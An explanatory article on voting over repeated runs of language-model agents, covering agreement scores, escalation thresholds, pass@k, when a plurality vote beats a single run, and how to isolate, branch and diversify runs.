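# Voting over repeated agent runs, and escalating when the runs disagree

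## What it means to run an agent several times and compare the results

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next one. Companies use such agents to fix bugs, answer customers, search the web and update business records. An agent given the same task twice will often take different steps and sometimes reach a different answer. One way to deal with this is to run the agent several times, return the most common answer, and treat disagreement as a reason to pass the task to a person or a stronger model.

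### What a run contains

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a loop that reads and updates a state. The state holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the list of available tools, and the condition of the outside world, including files, databases, and the clock. In each round, the program gives the model the relevant part of the state as text. The model generates text, which the program parses into an action such as a database lookup. A tool executes the action, and the result becomes part of the state for the next round.

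A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a single sequence:

$$(C,\; G_1, R_1,\; G_2, R_2,\; \ldots,\; G_K, R_K)$$

Here $C$ is the opening instructions and the task, $G_k$ is the text the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is the response from the tools, and $K$ is the number of steps. The run includes the tool responses because the model reads them, and they influence everything it generates afterwards.

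When a customer contests a bill, an agent that settles invoice disputes might look up the order, read the contract, check the delivery note and return the amount owed, 120 euros. The run contains the lookups, the rows and documents that came back, the model's reasoning in between, and the figure of 120 euros.

### Why the same task gives different runs

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

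$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The operator sets the temperature $T$. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. The probability of a lookup rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. So at temperature 1, more than a third of runs start with something other than the lookup. A difference of a few tokens can therefore change what the agent does. For example, a run that escalates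 immediately may never read the order record.

Repeated runs at temperature zero often produce different text, even though the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and servers vary the order depending on which requests they process together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a change in the last digits can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The agent's tools also add variation, since a database row can change between runs and a request can time out.

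Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. They collected 60,000 runs from three models in two scaffolds (the program around the model), running each configuration through the benchmark ten times. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

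Results on shorter tasks are more mixed. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents had three tools and took four or five steps on average. At temperature 0.7, the ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model. In a smaller test at temperature zero, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence in every run of a question, while Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 distinct sequences.

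### Where the vote comes from

The idea of voting over repeated attempts is older than most of today's agents. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for models that answered questions without tools. Researchers had already found that a model did better on arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples, because the model then wrote out its own intermediate steps before answering. The usual practice was to generate one such chain of reasoning, taking the most probable token each time. Wang and colleagues kept the prompt but sampled many chains at random, extracted the final answer from each, ignored the reasoning, and returned the most frequent answer:

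$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 when chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find how far he rode between the stops. The single most probable chain subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other located the second stop at mile 45.

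Voting relies on the intuition that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, even though their steps may differ, while mistaken chains tend to reach different ones. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about how models err, and it fails when many runs share a mistake.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a vote over 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. These results come from 2022 models, on problems that are easy for current models, but the procedure has lasted, partly because it is so simple. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the whole chain, adjusted for length, yielded 74.1% with PaLM, no better than counting votes equally.

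Strictly, the rule is a plurality vote, in which the answer with the most votes wins, even with fewer than half. Most of the literature still calls this a "majority vote", and *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) explicitly uses the term to mean plurality.

### Choosing an output and deciding whether to trust it

Suppose that the invoice agent runs five times on one dispute and returns 120, 120, 95, 120 and 120. The vote returns 120. Four runs in five gave that answer, and this share is the agreement score. Write $n_a$ for the number of runs, out of $k$ on a task $x$, that return the answer $a$. Mehta's definition is then

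$$s(x) = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

which here gives $s = 4/5 = 0.8$. Now suppose that a second dispute produces 120, 120, 95, 130 and 88. The vote again returns 120, this time on two votes out of five, and the score drops to 0.4. An operator who looked only at the output of the vote could not tell the two cases apart.

Voting produces an output however little the runs agree. The score becomes useful when the operator sets a threshold $\tau$, accepts the output if $s(x) \geq \tau$, and otherwise escalates, which means passing the task to a person or a stronger model, or sampling more runs. With $\tau = 0.8$, the operator accepts 120 for the first invoice and sends the second to an accountant.

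These two uses can succeed or fail separately. A vote raises accuracy only when it replaces a single run's wrong answer with a right one, and lowers it when it does the opposite. The score can justify the extra runs even if the vote never changes an answer, as long as the tasks with low agreement are the ones the agent gets wrong. Wang and colleagues had already noticed this second use. They found that on GSM8K the share of chains that gave the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of uncertainty. For agents, the score may matter more than the vote, since Mehta found that voting over three runs added at most two points of accuracy.

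A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the runs gave the same answer. It is not the probability that the answer is right, because five runs that misread a contract clause in the same way will score 1. The number of runs also limits the possible scores. A single run always scores 1, and five runs can score only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so with five runs, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 have the same effect.

### From a chain of reasoning to an agent

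Unlike a chain of reasoning, which produces only text, an agent can use tools to issue a refund, edit a file or send an email. Five runs of the invoice agent with live access to the payment system could therefore credit the customer five times before the votes are counted. Shared tools can also make the votes depend on each other. If the first run marks the invoice as settled at 95, the second may read that entry and return 95 only because of it, so the two votes carry no more information than one. Mehta avoided this by giving every run a fixed collection of documents and tools that kept no memory between runs, and gives a database modified by earlier runs as an example of what would break the independence assumption.

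An agent's early actions strongly affect the rest of its run because all later steps build on their results. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token, they found that the first difference often came within the first few percent of the text, after which the runs pursued different solutions. In Mehta's experiments, the first search query largely determined the course of the run. On one 28-point task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one run worked through the stage in ERPNext, an accounting and inventory system, and then stalled, while another run by the same model scored nothing. Results on the benchmark varied most on tasks that spanned several applications, where runs have more decisions on which to differ. A run of 50 steps still counts as only one vote, and a bad second step can waste the 48 that follow. If the model's preferred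 first action is a mistake, most runs will make it and their result will win the vote.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two outputs agree. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and noted that extending it to open text would require such a measure. An amount owed is easy to compare, but two patches can fix the same bug with different code, two reports can reach the same conclusion in different words, and two customer records can differ only in a timestamp. If the program counts only exact matches, each of these outputs gets one vote, the score falls to its minimum of $1/k$, and every such task looks uncertain.

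### Oracle accuracy and the gap below it

Voting is one example of a selector, a rule that picks one output from a set of completed runs. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which a function scores each candidate based on the task, the candidate and the rest of the set, and the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. In voting, the score is how often the candidate's answer appears in the set. Other selectors base the score on the reasoning behind an answer, or on a model's judgment of the answer.

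All of them share a ceiling. If none of the runs is correct, no selector can return a correct one. Oracle accuracy is the share of tasks on which at least one sampled run is correct, and only a selector that already knew the answers could be sure of reaching it. Researchers usually report it as pass@k. With $m$ saved runs of a task, of which $c$ are correct, the chance that a random subset of $k$ runs contains a correct one is

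$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. Ten saved runs with three correct give $1 - 21/252 \approx 0.92$ for subsets of five. With $k = 1$ there is nothing to select, and oracle accuracy, vote accuracy and the accuracy of a single run are the same number.

The gap between a single run's success rate and the ceiling can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview, in one of their two scaffolds, solved 34.4% of issues on a single attempt and 52.9% on at least one of five. For the stronger Devstral-2, in the other scaffold, the figures were 63.5% and 76.2%.

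More runs raise oracle accuracy, the chance that at least one run is correct, but they do not necessarily bring the vote's accuracy closer to it. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers that a run returns with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where only the first is correct. The chance that at least one run is correct is $1 - 0.8^k$, or 0.67 for five runs and 0.99 for twenty. But as runs are added, the vote becomes more likely to choose the second answer, and its accuracy tends to zero, compared with 0.2 for a single run. This happens even if the runs do not influence each other. As the number of runs grows, the gap between oracle accuracy and the vote's accuracy approaches the share of tasks on which a correct answer is possible but is not the most probable one.

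Marina and colleagues give a real example in which a model was asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. In 99 samples, it answered "Stephen King" 47 times and "Dean Koontz", the correct answer, 42 times. (One sample said "steven king", which was counted as a different author.) The vote is therefore wrong, although the oracle is right. The agreement score is 0.47, so a threshold of one half would have sent the question to a person.

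Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, looked for a gap between pass@k and the results of selecting one run, using agents on long search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one run to four raised pass@k by roughly half on average. Voting scored below pass@k, as did two methods in which the model judged its own runs, and in some cases the results got worse as runs were added. The main finding is how little of the increase these methods captured, since by definition no selection method can exceed pass@k. One of the two self-judging methods is also hard to compare with the others, because its score measures how often the model recognised a correct run as correct, not how often it returned one.

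A better selector could not close the whole gap. On a yes-or-no question, the oracle is credited with a success whenever two runs disagree, because one of them must be right, even if both were guesses.

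## Working out whether a vote will beat a single run

A yes-or-no question is also the easiest case in which to calculate what a vote does. Suppose that every run answers correctly with probability $p$, that no run influences another, and that the number of runs $k$ is odd, which rules out ties. The number of correct runs then follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is right whenever more than half of the runs are:

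$$V_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and five runs, the probability that exactly three runs are correct is 0.346, four is 0.259, and all five is 0.078. The vote is therefore correct with probability 0.683, about eight points better than a single run. With $p = 0.4$, the same sum is 0.317, about eight points worse than a single run. The gain and loss are equal because voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often.

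Two extra runs can change the outcome only when the earlier runs split by a single vote and both new ones side with the minority. If the first $2m-1$ runs gave the correct answer a one-vote lead, the change is a loss. If they left it one vote behind, the change is a gain. Subtracting the probability of the loss from that of the gain leaves

$$V_{2m+1}(p) - V_{2m-1}(p) = \binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1)$$

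On a two-answer task, adding runs raises the vote's accuracy if $p$ is above one half and lowers it if $p$ is below. The change gets smaller as runs are added. At $p = 0.6$, going from one run to three adds 4.8 percentage points, and going from nine to eleven adds 2.0. If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of runs wastes one, because four runs are exactly as accurate as three.

### The correct answer only has to lead

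Most tasks allow more than two answers, and the correct one can then win with far less than half of the votes. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a run returns answer $a$, and let $y$ be the correct answer. As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes settles at its probability, so the vote ends up right exactly when

$$p_y > \max_{a \neq y} p_a$$

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove this condition and use it to define difficulty. A task is easy if the correct answer is the most probable one, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. "Hard" in this sense depends on how often the model gives each answer, and may not match what a person would find difficult.

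On a task where the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, a single run is right 30% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote over three runs is right 34% of the time, a vote over five 43%, and a vote over a hundred at least 97%. If one wrong answer has probability 0.4 instead, a single run is still right 30% of the time, but the vote's accuracy tends to zero as runs are added, as in the *TRACE* example. Predicting the vote's accuracy therefore requires knowing how the errors are spread across wrong answers, as well as how often single runs succeed.

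The size of the lead determines how many runs the vote needs. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, puts the chance of a wrong vote at no more than

$$\sum_{a \neq y} \left[\,1 - \left(\sqrt{p_y} - \sqrt{p_a}\right)^2\right]^k$$

In the example with seven wrong answers, each term is about $0.946^k$, which gives the 97% figure. A narrow lead requires many more runs. If the correct answer has probability 0.35 and its closest rival 0.30, it takes roughly 700 runs for the correct answer to be ahead of that rival 95% of the time. Few operators will run an agent 700 times on one task, so the limit matters little in practice when the top two answers are close.

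### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

An operator usually faces a mixture of tasks. Suppose each task has two possible answers, and a single run is right with probability 0.8 on half of the tasks and 0.4 on the other half.

| Runs | Tasks at 0.8 | Tasks at 0.4 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.628 |
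| 11 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

As runs are added, accuracy on the easy tasks rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on the hard tasks falls more slowly but for longer. By the formula for two extra runs, the ratio of the gain to the loss is $3 \times (2/3)^m$. This ratio is 2 for the step from one run to three ($m = 1$), 1.33 for the next step and 0.89 for the one after, so accuracy peaks at five runs.

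This account comes from Chen and colleagues, who also derive a closed formula for the best number of runs in such a mixture. The formula gives 5.4 here, and its rounded result matched the observed optimum every time on their simulated datasets. However, their theorem for sorting mixtures into rising and falling cases has its conditions on the share of easy tasks the wrong way round. Applied as printed, it wrongly predicts that accuracy rises steadily for the mixture in the table.

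Accuracy can also dip slightly before it rises. If a single run has a 0.65 chance of success on half the tasks and a 0.1 chance on the other half, accuracy goes from 0.375 with one run to 0.373 with three and 0.387 with five, then climbs towards 0.5 as more runs are added. An operator who tried only three runs would conclude that voting didn't help.

Chen and colleagues found the rise and fall in real data too. They asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, by choosing among four verdicts. As they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000, the vote's accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy improved steadily on the easy claims and got steadily worse on the hard ones. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 is a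 very old model, but the argument depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on which model produces them.

With enough runs, the vote's accuracy equals $L$, the share of tasks that are easy, so the vote beats a single run when $L > \bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy of a single run. On a task that a single run gets right with probability $p$, the vote gains $1 - p$ if the task is easy and loses $p$ if it is hard. In the table, $L$ is 0.5 and $\bar p$ is 0.6, so a large vote does worse than a single run, even though a vote over five runs does slightly better.

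### Independent runs and "correlated errors"

A common explanation for a disappointing vote is that the runs make correlated errors. Yet fresh runs of one model on one task are independent, provided that the operator resets the tools between them. The correlation appears only when someone pools results over many tasks. A wrong run is then a sign that the task is hard for this model, and so that the next run will probably be wrong as well. If $p_x$ is the single-run accuracy on task $x$, the correlation between the correctness of two runs of the same task is

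$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}$$

For the mixture in the table this is $0.04/0.24$, or about 0.17, even though no run influenced another. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that more sampling may reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error.

A model's average accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to how well a vote will do. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) published repeated samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed them. A single sample from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time. If every question had this accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, a vote over 50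 samples would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. The actual votes were wrong 52% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues simulated the votes using each question's own measured accuracy, still spreading the errors evenly, the votes were wrong 46% of the time. Most of the failure therefore comes from differences between questions.

Analysts sometimes summarise the correlation as an effective number of runs. The average of $n$ results with variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $r$ has variance $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)r]/n$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent results, gives

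$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 1/6$, five runs count as three, and no number of runs counts as more than six. The formula is a sound measure of how precisely the runs estimate the model's average accuracy. In an evaluation, it is a good argument for spending money on new tasks instead of more runs of the old ones.

It fails as a guide to voting. Six independent runs with accuracy 0.6 would give a vote accuracy of 0.683, but the vote accuracy in the table tends to 0.5 as runs are added. No other formula based only on $\bar p$ and $r$ can work either. In a second mixture, 80% of tasks have accuracy 0.7 and 20% have accuracy 0.2. The average is again 0.6 and the correlation again 1/6, but the vote accuracy is 0.681 with five runs and 0.740 with eleven, and it tends to 0.8. Voting does better on the second mixture because the correct answer is the most likely one on a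 larger share of its tasks, and $r$ does not measure that share.

### What happens on hard questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the vote's accuracy on each question with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Before looking at 151 of the questions, he had registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. It did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

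Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, even though voting hurt most questions. A question that single samples get right 10% of the time counts as harmed if the vote gets it wrong, but its accuracy falls by only ten points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained 66 or 70. The number of harmed questions therefore matters less to an operator who cares about the total number of correct outputs than to someone who has to answer for particular tasks. On hard tasks, the vote turns occasional successes into nearly certain failures.

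The result also depends on how weak these models are. Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPQA's wrong options were designed to look plausible. Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment on three reasoning models, which write long hidden deliberations before answering, but could not get comparable results on hosted services within his budget. Close questions also add some noise, because with about 64 samples per question, a 64-sample vote can usually be held only once for each question.

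An operator who could identify the hard questions could gain a lot of accuracy. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen's accuracy 10 to 12 points above a single sample's, but this requires knowing the answers. He also tried a rule that doesn't require them. It takes eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% agree on it, and otherwise votes over 64. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when voting over 64 samples every time. The rule saved computing, using about 40 samples per question on average, but it did not avoid the losses.

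Ding's data cover stronger models and a second kind of question. In a graduate course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding mainly asks whether agreement predicts correctness and does not compare the vote with a single sample, but Zhang and colleagues report accuracies and vote error rates for the same data that allow this comparison. "With reasoning" marks prompts that asked the model to reason before answering.

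| Model | Questions | Single sample | Vote over 50 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 47.4% | 48.0% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | GPQA | 55.0% | 58.1% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 38.5% | 40.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 12.3% | 16.7% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 26.0% | 30.6% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | AIME | 37.5% | 44.2% | 6.7 |
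| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 16.3% | 22.9% | 6.6 |

The vote is more accurate than a single run in every row, but the gains are small for fifty times the work. They are larger on AIME, although the models are less accurate there. This fits the plurality condition, since wrong answers on AIME can be spread over a thousand numbers, which lets the correct answer lead with a modest share of the votes, while a GPQA question has only three wrong options.

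Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions by single-sample accuracy. On a group of GPQA questions where GPT-4.1 nano was right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by nine points. Such a loss is almost inevitable, because if the correct option gets 13% of the answers, at least one of the other three must get 29% or more.

The same wrong answer wins the vote surprisingly often. Ding found that on 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confident error, with at least 80% of the samples agreeing and at most 30% correct. On two questions whose correct option was B, all the participants got C, across several models and prompts. Ding notes that some of these questions may have faulty answer keys. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if many questions have a wrong answer that a model keeps giving however many times it is sampled.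 Ding also found signs that different models share some of these errors.

### Running a pilot

An operator can estimate $L$ and $\bar p$ from a sample of past tasks whose correct outputs are known. Ten runs on each of 50 to 100 tasks are enough for a first answer. For each task, the operator counts the correct runs and checks whether the correct answer got more votes than any wrong one, scoring a two-way tie as one half. The share of tasks on which the correct answer leads estimates $L$, the accuracy at which the vote should level off. The share of all runs that were correct estimates $\bar p$, the accuracy of a single run.

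Suppose that a company tests its invoice agent on 80 old disputes and gets these results:

| Disputes | Correct runs out of ten | Result of the vote | Vote minus single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | right | 0 |
| 22 | 6 | right | +0.4 |
| 4 | 4, tied with a wrong answer | right half the time | +0.1 |
| 14 | 3, behind a wrong answer | wrong | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | wrong | 0 |

The correct answer leads on 52 disputes and ties on four. Counting each tie as half puts the plateau at 54/80, or 67.5%. Of the 800 runs, 490 were correct, so a single run scores 61.3% on average, and voting should gain about six points. The standard deviation of the last column over the 80 disputes is 0.24. Dividing it by the square root of 80 gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. The pilot supports voting, though the benefit could be very small.

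The pilot measures the accuracy of a ten-run vote, which can be well above the plateau because ten runs do not always show which answer truly leads. In the mixture of tasks at 0.8 and 0.4, the correct answer would appear to lead on about 62% of tasks, when the true share is 50%. This error matters little to an operator who plans to use five or ten runs. An operator who wants to use fifty should first collect more runs on the tasks where the top two answers finished within two votes of each other.

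The same ten runs can also show how accuracy changes with smaller votes. Bahuguna computed his curves by repeatedly drawing subsets of the saved samples and taking the vote in each. When there were few enough subsets, he used them all. Ten runs contain only 252 subsets of five, so a short program can go through every one without more model calls. If accuracy at five runs is close to accuracy at ten, the extra five are probably not worth paying for.

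The prediction holds only for tasks and settings like those in the pilot. A sample of unusually clean disputes will contain too few hard ones and overstate the plateau. Even small changes in presentation can matter. When Ding shuffled the order of the options in 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's vote fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. The pilot should therefore use the same prompt, tools and temperature as the deployed agent.

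A pilot on tasks with known answers can show whether voting beats a single run across the whole stream of tasks. It cannot identify which new tasks are hard, and Bahuguna's rule, which doesn't use known answers, also failed to do this. If voting accuracy is predicted to plateau below the accuracy of a single run, the operator should not rely on a large vote. The operator should then pay for extra runs only if a smaller vote beat a single run in the pilot, or if agreement among the runs helps to decide which tasks to escalate.

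## Sampling the runs: how many, how varied, and when to stop

An operator who decides to use several runs first has to keep them from affecting each other, and from affecting customers before anyone has chosen among them.

### Giving each run its own environment

Every run should start from the same state, with its own copy of whatever the agent can change. For a coding agent, that can be a fresh container, a disposable software environment that starts from a fixed image. For the invoice agent, it can be a snapshot of the order, contract and payment records from just before the first run. The snapshot also ensures that every run reads the same records. If a missing delivery note arrives halfway through and only the later runs can read it, their disagreement with the earlier runs will have little to do with the agent.

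A copy cannot isolate actions that affect the outside world, such as payments, emails and writes to a shared database. The tools for these actions should queue each request and send the agent a realistic reply, for example that the refund is awaiting approval. After the operator chooses a run, the program executes that run's queued requests once and deletes the other queues. Before executing them, it should check that the live records still match the snapshot, because a colleague may have already settled the dispute.

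Some tasks do not fit this scheme. If the agent has to email a customer and use the reply, a simulated reply can't replace the real one, so each run has to stop once it has drafted the email. The operator then picks one draft, sends it, and starts a new set of runs when the customer replies.

Isolating the runs from one another also makes the vote more accurate. In the earlier two-answer example, five independent runs with an accuracy of 0.6 gave a vote that was right 68.3% of the time. Suppose instead that the runs happen in sequence, the first saves its figure to a shared ledger, and each later run copies that figure half of the time. The vote's accuracy drops to 61.7%, barely better than a single run's 60%. Copying harms the agreement score even more. All five runs now agree 34% of the time instead of 9%, but their unanimous answers are right only 72% of the time instead of 88%.

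An agent's long-term memory can have the same effect, so the operator should freeze or copy that too. Simultaneous runs can also overload a service and all fail for the same reason. Prompt caching, in which a provider reuses computation for text that several requests share, is probably harmless. Mehta notes that it should affect speed but not output.

### Where to branch

Full reruns repeat everything, including steps that come out the same each time. You can instead run the agent once up to some point and sample several continuations from there. If a fraction $f$ of a run's cost comes before the branch, $k$ continuations cost as much as $f + k(1-f)$ full runs instead of $k$. With 90% of the cost before the branch, five continuations cost as much as 1.4 full runs, or somewhat more if the provider charges each one for rereading the shared history.

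An early example is *RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which diagnoses failed computing jobs at Alibaba Cloud. The agent investigated once, always taking the most probable token, and began sampling only when it was about to submit its findings, a method known in the paper as trajectory-level self-consistency. Each of the ten samples could take a few more actions before reporting, and in the best version a model merged the reports into one. The agent ran on Vicuna-13B, which was small even then, and sampling from the first step made it call tools that did not exist. Sampling that early lowered the share of runs that finished within 15 steps from 99.4% to 70.2% and raised the share of invalid actions from 7.9% to 44.8%.

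Late branching produced small gains. When GPT-4 graded diagnoses of 161 failed jobs, the average score out of ten was 5.22 without sampling, 5.38 when every sample had to report immediately, and 5.47 when samples could take further actions. Engineers rated diagnoses of unfamiliar failures 2.47 out of five without sampling and 2.92 with it. The gains levelled off at about 20 samples. None of these comparisons tested late branching against combining full reruns, so they do not show that late branching is better.

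With newer models, there is less reason to avoid sampling from the start. When Mehta ran four of them on 20 questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, each model's accuracy varied by at most two points. GPT-4o, an older model, did nine points better at temperature zero. For most current agents, the main argument for late branching is that it costs less.

However, continuations inherit every mistake made before the branch. Suppose a dispute has two possible answers and the agent opens the right contract in 70% of runs. It reports the correct amount 80% of the time with the right contract and 10% with the wrong one. A single run is then right 59% of the time. The table compares voting over continuations, which branch after the agent has opened a contract, with voting over full reruns.

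| | Continuations | Full reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of five votes, in runs | 1.4 | 5 |
| Vote correct, five votes | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer gets at least four of five votes | 28% | 9% |
| Vote correct, eleven votes | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Vote correct, in the limit | 70% | 100% |

With five votes, late branching is as accurate as full reruns and takes far less compute. But it is a poor basis for deciding when to escalate, because continuations from the wrong contract usually agree with each other. If the operator accepts outputs with an agreement score of at least 0.8, 35% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 23% for full reruns. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that continuations are independent only given their shared opening. Sampling more of them therefore shows what the agent tends to answer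 after that opening, not overall.

Saved runs from a pilot can show where to branch. Steps that come out the same in nearly every run, such as opening the customer's ticket, are safe to share, but the first real choice usually isn't. In Mehta's experiments, that choice was the first search query, and sharing it would have hidden much of the disagreement.

### Making the runs differ

Temperature is the simplest source of variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had not varied at all at temperature zero. At 0.7, in the same test on 20 questions, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 distinct action sequences in five runs, respectively.

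This works only if the provider applies the temperature setting. At first, Gemini 3 Pro returned identical action sequences in over 99% of Mehta's runs, even at temperature 0.7. The endpoint serving the model did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches the given value. With top-p at 0.95, ten runs of a question produced 3.2 distinct sequences on average.

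Such a fault looks the same as certainty, because nearly every task gets an agreement score of 1, including tasks on which the model is guessing. Even the strictest threshold then accepts almost everything, and the vote returns what a single run would have returned but costs several times as much. Gemini was right on about 72% of the questions, so an operator who trusted the scores would have accepted wrong answers to more than a quarter of the questions.

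A short test before launch can catch this. The operator runs 20 varied tasks several times each and counts the tasks on which every run took the same sequence of actions. If a working setup gives identical sequences on half of such tasks, it has about a one in a million chance of doing so on all 20. Comparing answers is less informative than comparing actions, because answers should agree on easy tasks. A fixed random seed or a cache that returns stored replies can also make runs identical, so the test is worth repeating after any change to the model or the software around it.

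Raising the temperature does not change which next token is most probable, so a mistake that was more common than the right choice usually stays more common. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Ali in which repeated samples from one model at a raised temperature varied across questions along at most one dimension beyond noise.

Changing the tools or the model can do more. If the invoice agent finds the right amount 40% of the time through text search and 90% of the time through a database query, splitting the runs evenly between them gives the right amount 65% of the time. When there are only two competing answers, the correct one now leads. But if the query is right only 50% of the time, the split gives the right amount 45% of the time and the wrong answer still leads. Variation helps when the alternative method does well on the tasks where the usual one fails. *Self-Consistency from Only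 Two Samples* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning problems by alternating between reasoning in words and writing short programs, and stopping early when the two kinds of answer agree. Rewording the prompt mainly helps with errors that the original wording causes.

*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of mixing models. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the best single model scored 84.8%, a vote over nine of its own samples 85.8%, and a vote over nine different models 87.0%. The 1.2-point gap between the two votes may overstate the benefit of mixing, because the listed settings include a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. If those settings also applied to the repeated samples, the samples would have varied little. An agreement score of 0.8 can mean something different for each mixture of models, so changing the mixture calls for a new pilot.

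### When to stop

The simplest plan is to fix the number of runs in advance. This is easy to budget for, and every agreement score has the same denominator. But it uses as many runs on a task where they all agree as on one where they are split.

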